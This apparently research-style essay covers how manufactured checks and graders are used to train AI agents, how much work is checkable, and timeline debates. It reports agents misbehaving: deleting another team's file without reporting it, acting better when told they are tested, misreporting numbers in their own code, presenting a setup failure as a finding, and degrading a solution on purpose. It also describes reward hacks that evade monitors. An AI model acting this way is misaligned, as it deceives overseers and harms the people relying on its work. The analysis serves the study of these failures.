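An agent's rate of misconduct in Vending-Bench could be higher or lower than its rate in a real shop, because knowing that it is in a simulation can make an agent behave better or worse. Fable's reasoning about the refund suggests that it might treat real customers better than simulated ones. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 behaved better when told it was in a test, which suggests that its real conduct could be worse.

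A model trained to maximize its final balance may also learn to refuse refunds to simulated customers, because refusing them earns more. Suppose it refuses 30% of valid refund requests when it classifies the customer as simulated and none when it classifies the customer as real. If it misclassifies 5% of real customers as simulated, it will refuse 1.5% of valid refund requests from real customers.

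### Wider checks and independent graders

A side-effect check tests whether a policy changed anything it should have left alone. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, Faisal reports, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. A verifier that measured only free space would have passed this run, while a comparison of all the files could have caught the deletion. In a simulated shop, the builder could subtract unpaid refunds from the final balance. These checks work only for harms that appear in the records, so detecting a cartel agreed by email would require someone to read the messages.

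Using several graders helps if they make different mistakes. If two graders each pass 10% of bad attempts and their errors are independent, only 1% of bad attempts pass both. But two language models are likely to share weaknesses, and training will reinforce attempts that fool both. In a customer-service task, a program that reads the database and a model that reads the reply to the customer are less likely to make the same mistake.

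Penalizing the cheating that a monitor detects can also teach the policy to cheat in ways the monitor misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) instead confined the update from each detected hack to a separate set of parameters, which they removed after training. This prevented hacks, including some that the monitor could not detect, and the model still learned the intended task. They have tested the method only on small models with simple monitors.

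Hidden tests stop a policy from writing code that satisfies only the tests it can see. The policy must not have access to them, but GPT-5.6 Sol's submissions show that detailed feedback can reveal them. A trainer can reduce this risk by limiting the feedback on each submission or by keeping a second set of tests out of the reward, as with held-back rubric criteria.

### Auditing successes and sampling real work

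Auditors should concentrate on attempts that passed, because training reinforces them. If 2% of passing attempts are exploits, a random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one, but the chance falls to 39% if only 0.5% are. Because random samples can miss rare exploits, auditors should look hardest at tasks that the policy had always failed until recently, where a shortcut also gets the largest advantage. Auditing only perfect scores would miss cases like the deliberately degraded solution from Claude Mythos.

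Auditors also have to check the work itself, because a model's account of it may be false. When graders accused Fable 5.2 of cheating, peralice at first suspected the graders were faulty because the model's explanations seemed honest. On closer inspection, peralice found that the model had misreported numbers in its own code.

Samples of real work can reveal faults that every simulated check shares. For a refund agent, a reviewer could pick 400 real cases at random and check whether each customer got what the shop owed. If the agent handled 80% of them correctly, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, small enough to show that a simulator's estimate of 95% was too high. The reviewer should check the payments a few weeks later instead of relying on customers' ratings.

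## How much economically valuable work has become checkable

No study has measured how much paid work trainers can now check automatically. The closest attempt is *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026), which estimates how well the tasks in American jobs suit reinforcement learning. Evaluations of models on real work provide indirect evidence because they can show whether models are also improving at work that is hard to check.

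### Rating the tasks in 894 occupations

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink took 17,951 task descriptions from O*NET, a US government database of occupations, and had a language model rate them. The model first decided whether each task requires a human body. The 43.9% of tasks that do, such as washing dishes or laying stone, scored zero because the index covers only environments that exist in software.

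The remaining tasks got eight scores from 1 to 10. The verification score runs from 1, for work on which even rare experts disagree, to 10, for work that a program can check. The others cover how cheaply a program could simulate the setting, whether the necessary information exists in digital form, how much one case differs from the next, how many decisions depend on earlier ones, how often feedback comes, whether software can operate the tools directly, and whether the task produces something a grader can inspect. If $\bar S$ is the average of the eight scores, the index is

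$$100\times\frac{\bar S-1}{9}.$$

Data entry clerks had the highest average rating, at 76, just ahead of proofreaders and payroll clerks. Computing and mathematical occupations averaged 56, office and administrative jobs 53, and construction 8. Ratings also depend on who does the task, so preparing a report is easier to train for when a statistical assistant is formatting tables than when a chief sustainability officer is weighing qualitative evidence.

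Anyone who wants a single figure for checkable work has to choose a cut-off. Among the digital tasks, the quartiles of the verification score are 3, 5 and 7, which imply these limits:

| Verification score required | Share of digital tasks | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | At least 75% | At least 42% |
| 5 or more | At least 50% | At least 28% |
| 7 or more | At least 25% | At least 14% |
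| 8 or more | At most 25% | At most 14% |

The same ratings therefore support an answer of more than two fifths or less than a seventh.

The overall index can hide that a task is hard to verify, because seven good scores make up for a bad one. A task that scores 2 for verification and 8 for everything else gets an index of 69, close to the average for tax preparers. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights by arguing that a task nobody can simulate is as unsuitable as one nobody can verify. That argument seems to better support using the lowest score, which would give the same task an index of 11.

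The definition of checkable also includes methods that don't exist yet, so the index doesn't measure how much work has already become checkable. The rating model's scores had to account for what might plausibly be achievable within five years, including progress in rubrics and model judges. Someone who trusts those methods less would give many tasks lower scores.

The choice of rating model matters less. Occupation averages from two other models correlated at about 0.97 with the first model's, although one of the two gave higher ratings overall (a mean of 33 against 29). But all three followed the same instructions, so they could share the same mistakes. A better test would be to have engineers build environments for a random sample of the tasks, then compare the environments' costs and error rates with the ratings.

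Other definitions produce different estimates. An older index by Eloundou and colleagues measures whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. Across all occupations, its main version has a correlation of 0.91 with the newer index. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink left out physical tasks, the correlation fell to 0.38, and it was slightly negative when they used the older index's human ratings. Most of the agreement came from both indices ruling out physical work. They differ mainly on research, engineering and writing, where a model can save a lot of time but its output is hard to verify.

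None of these shares measures economic value, because each task counts about equally whether it takes a minute or a month. Wages are a rough guide to that value. The average index rises from 34 in the lowest-paid tenth of positions to 43 in the eighth tenth, then falls to 39 in the highest-paid tenth, so checkable work is not limited to low-paid positions. Executives score lower than any other seniority level.

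In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing test domains by their share of today's economy, because they expect AI's impact to be very uneven. Their benchmark focuses on fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. If they are right, a small share of tasks could account for much of the value.

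### Progress on work that is hard to check

If easy checking drives progress, AI should improve faster at tasks rated easy to check than at those rated hard to check. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have not yet compared their index with actual automation. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI ability began improving faster around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify. Its measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, so they can't show whether progress depends on how easily a task can be checked.

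AI models are improving rapidly at checkable work. The evaluation group METR measures how long a skilled human would need for the tasks a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. In a separate test, Claude Opus 5.5 beat expert solutions on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026). Agents had up to 12 hours to improve a working program, and hidden tests then scored the result.

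METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its own researchers then judged. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, yet they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These results are hard to reconcile, though perhaps a design can meet the standard without being worth using.

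Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) used conceptual arguments with existing ratings when it evaluated Opus 5.5 before release. The ratings serve as an answer key, so even this test of judgment depends on a check that had to be constructed.

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by hand. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models met 65% of the grading criteria on average, but every piece of work would have needed revision or been unusable. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with such a low limit on output length that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

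In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, a large difference in the quality of real work that did not show up in Epoch's index of benchmark results, where the two roughly tie. The task averages understate progress, because Epoch removes tasks that models can do. It dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began producing an acceptable chart on most first attempts, and now partly automates that step.

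OpenAI's figures come from tasks that its researchers give to AI agents in the course of their work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs finished models. A program can test much of that code, so models do not always do best at checkable work.

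Scores depend heavily on the standard the work must meet. In OpenAI's GDPval, professionals compare a model's work with another professional's on tasks from 44 occupations. When OpenAI introduced it in September 2025, the best model won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. A month later, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures whether a client would accept an AI agent's work on a complete freelance project. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of 240 projects. Newer models have replaced the ones in both tests, but the contrast shows that a good score on self-contained tasks is weak evidence of success on whole projects.

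### Why these results don't isolate manufactured checks

A new model usually differs from the previous one in its initial training data, size, tools and use of reasoning, as well as its training environments. Laboratories don't publish enough detail to separate these effects. To measure how much manufactured checks contribute, a laboratory would need to train two copies of the same model with equal computing power, one only on mathematics and code and the other also on office environments, then test both on real work. Anthropic came close to such an experiment when it removed business training from Opus 4.8, but other things changed as well.

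OpenAI's figures also depend on which tasks its researchers choose to delegate. Suppose agents complete 60% of routine tasks and 20% of hard ones. If researchers learn to delegate better and routine tasks go from 10% to 65% of what they delegate, overall success rises from 24% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. A shift that large is unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the increase.

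Use of AI is an even weaker guide. OpenAI reports that median use of its Codex agent among its legal staff was 13 times as high in June 2026 as in November 2025. The staff evidently find it useful, but the figure doesn't show how often the agent's legal work is right.

Some evidence about real work also comes from artificial tasks. OpenAI cites GPT-6 Astra's score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark, to support a claim about efficiency in real knowledge work. A model trained on similar tasks could do well on the benchmark and still struggle with the unusual cases that come up in a real office.

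### The dispute over timelines

Wei's "verifier's law" predicts the fastest progress where checking is easiest. This fits the contrast between METR's coding tasks and its evaluation designs, and the difference at Epoch between well-defined and open-ended work. OpenAI's poor results on inference code suggest that other obstacles matter too, such as understanding a large, unfamiliar system.

The law also becomes hard to test once people can create checks. If a model improves at writing legal memos, a supporter can credit the rubrics someone wrote for them, and if it doesn't, the supporter can say the rubrics were poor. A fair test needs ratings fixed in advance. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have published their task-level scores, so researchers could later check whether models improved most on the highest-rated tasks.

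Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize predict that training agents in thousands of varied environments will enable them to adapt to new tasks. They compare today's reinforcement learning with language models before GPT-3, when developers usually adapted a model to one narrow task at a time. GPT-3 had learned from so much varied text that it could attempt new tasks after seeing a few examples.

The 2026 experiments partly support this. Models trained in one simulated company improved in others, and adding new kinds of environment helped more than more training in familiar ones. But most gains on outside tests were modest, and no published experiment has trained a leading model in thousands of distinct environments.

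METR's measurements also show no sudden jump like the one Mechanize describes. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, noted that greatly increased reinforcement learning had brought no very large jumps, even on easily verified programming tasks. At that time, the length of task that models could complete was doubling about every 135 days. It now doubles every 3.6 months (about 110 days), which is faster but still gradual.

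Forecasters have struggled to predict even this relatively steady trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January that models would reach tasks of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original prediction, though METR had changed the tasks by then.

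Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argued in December 2025 that the environment industry is evidence against short timelines to human-level AI. Laboratories pay to teach models individual skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel, whereas a person can learn unfamiliar software at work without a specially built course. Patel argued that if models could soon learn that way, much of this training would be pointless, and if they can't, human-level AI is not close.

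Some evidence supports Patel's point about learning. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after Epoch AI gave it many examples of Epoch's graphic style. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game. But the rapid progress on METR's tasks shows that training skills in advance need not be slow. Such training could also help a model learn new things later, in which case it would not be pointless.

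Whether training on a task is worth the cost may depend largely on how many firms need the same skill. Suppose one firm has an unusual monthly report that takes an employee five hours at $40 an hour, or $2,400 a year. Training on 100 tasks based on that report might cost $260,000 at the low prices described earlier, and the firm would need more than a century to recover the money. If 1,000 firms produced the same report, their combined savings would cover the cost in about six weeks. Manufactured checks therefore suit work that many firms share, such as payroll, much better than the habits of a single office, where a worker who learns on the job has a large advantage.

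*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do at work. Naam estimates that, for an 80% success rate, benchmarks imply tasks 33 times as long as those OpenAI's agents complete inside the company. Measurement error may explain part of the gap. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that plausible errors in the human completion times could shift METR's task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Correcting for an overestimate that large would still leave a 14-fold gap.

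That gap may be only a delay. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months. Performance on real work would then reach today's benchmark level in mid-2028 if it improves at the same rate. Naam disputes that it will, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks implied. Four months is a short period, and the mix of tasks may have changed, but a longer series of such data would be better evidence about timelines than another benchmark score.

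### Models that build their own training

Language models now write environments, invent tasks, repair faulty websites and grade the results. A better model can do each of these jobs better, and its successor trains on its output. Newsroom America cites a METR study that found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. That estimate covers all of AI's help with research, of which building environments is only one part.

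Training would still be expensive if models built the software and tasks for free. The earlier cost estimate for 1,000 tasks would fall by only 8% at the low end and 49% at the high end, because the rest is the cost of computing. The larger benefit may be speed, since a laboratory could replace tasks as soon as its policy had mastered them.

The models' weaknesses on open-ended work matter here because designing a good environment is itself open-ended. An agent that misreads its own setup error as a finding, as GPT-6 Astra did, could also mistake a broken environment for a difficult one. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A grader with that preference would reward a policy for imitating the grader's style, and the next grader might inherit the preference.

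Missing requirements are harder to notice than grading errors. Suppose a company's expense rules contain 100 requirements, and the model that writes the environment overlooks 10 of them. The model trained in this environment gets no reward for following those 10, and if it later writes environments itself, it may leave them out too. A second copy of the model that wrote the environment can find at most two of the omissions if it overlooks eight of the same requirements. An accountant who overlooks a random tenth of the requirements would find nine on average.

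Information from real work can break this cycle. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite a Reuters report that Meta has begun recording employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screens to train agents. Such recordings can reveal steps that a model would leave out, such as phoning a supplier whose invoice looks odd. But they don't capture what the supplier said, and a policy that copies them will also learn the employees' mistakes.
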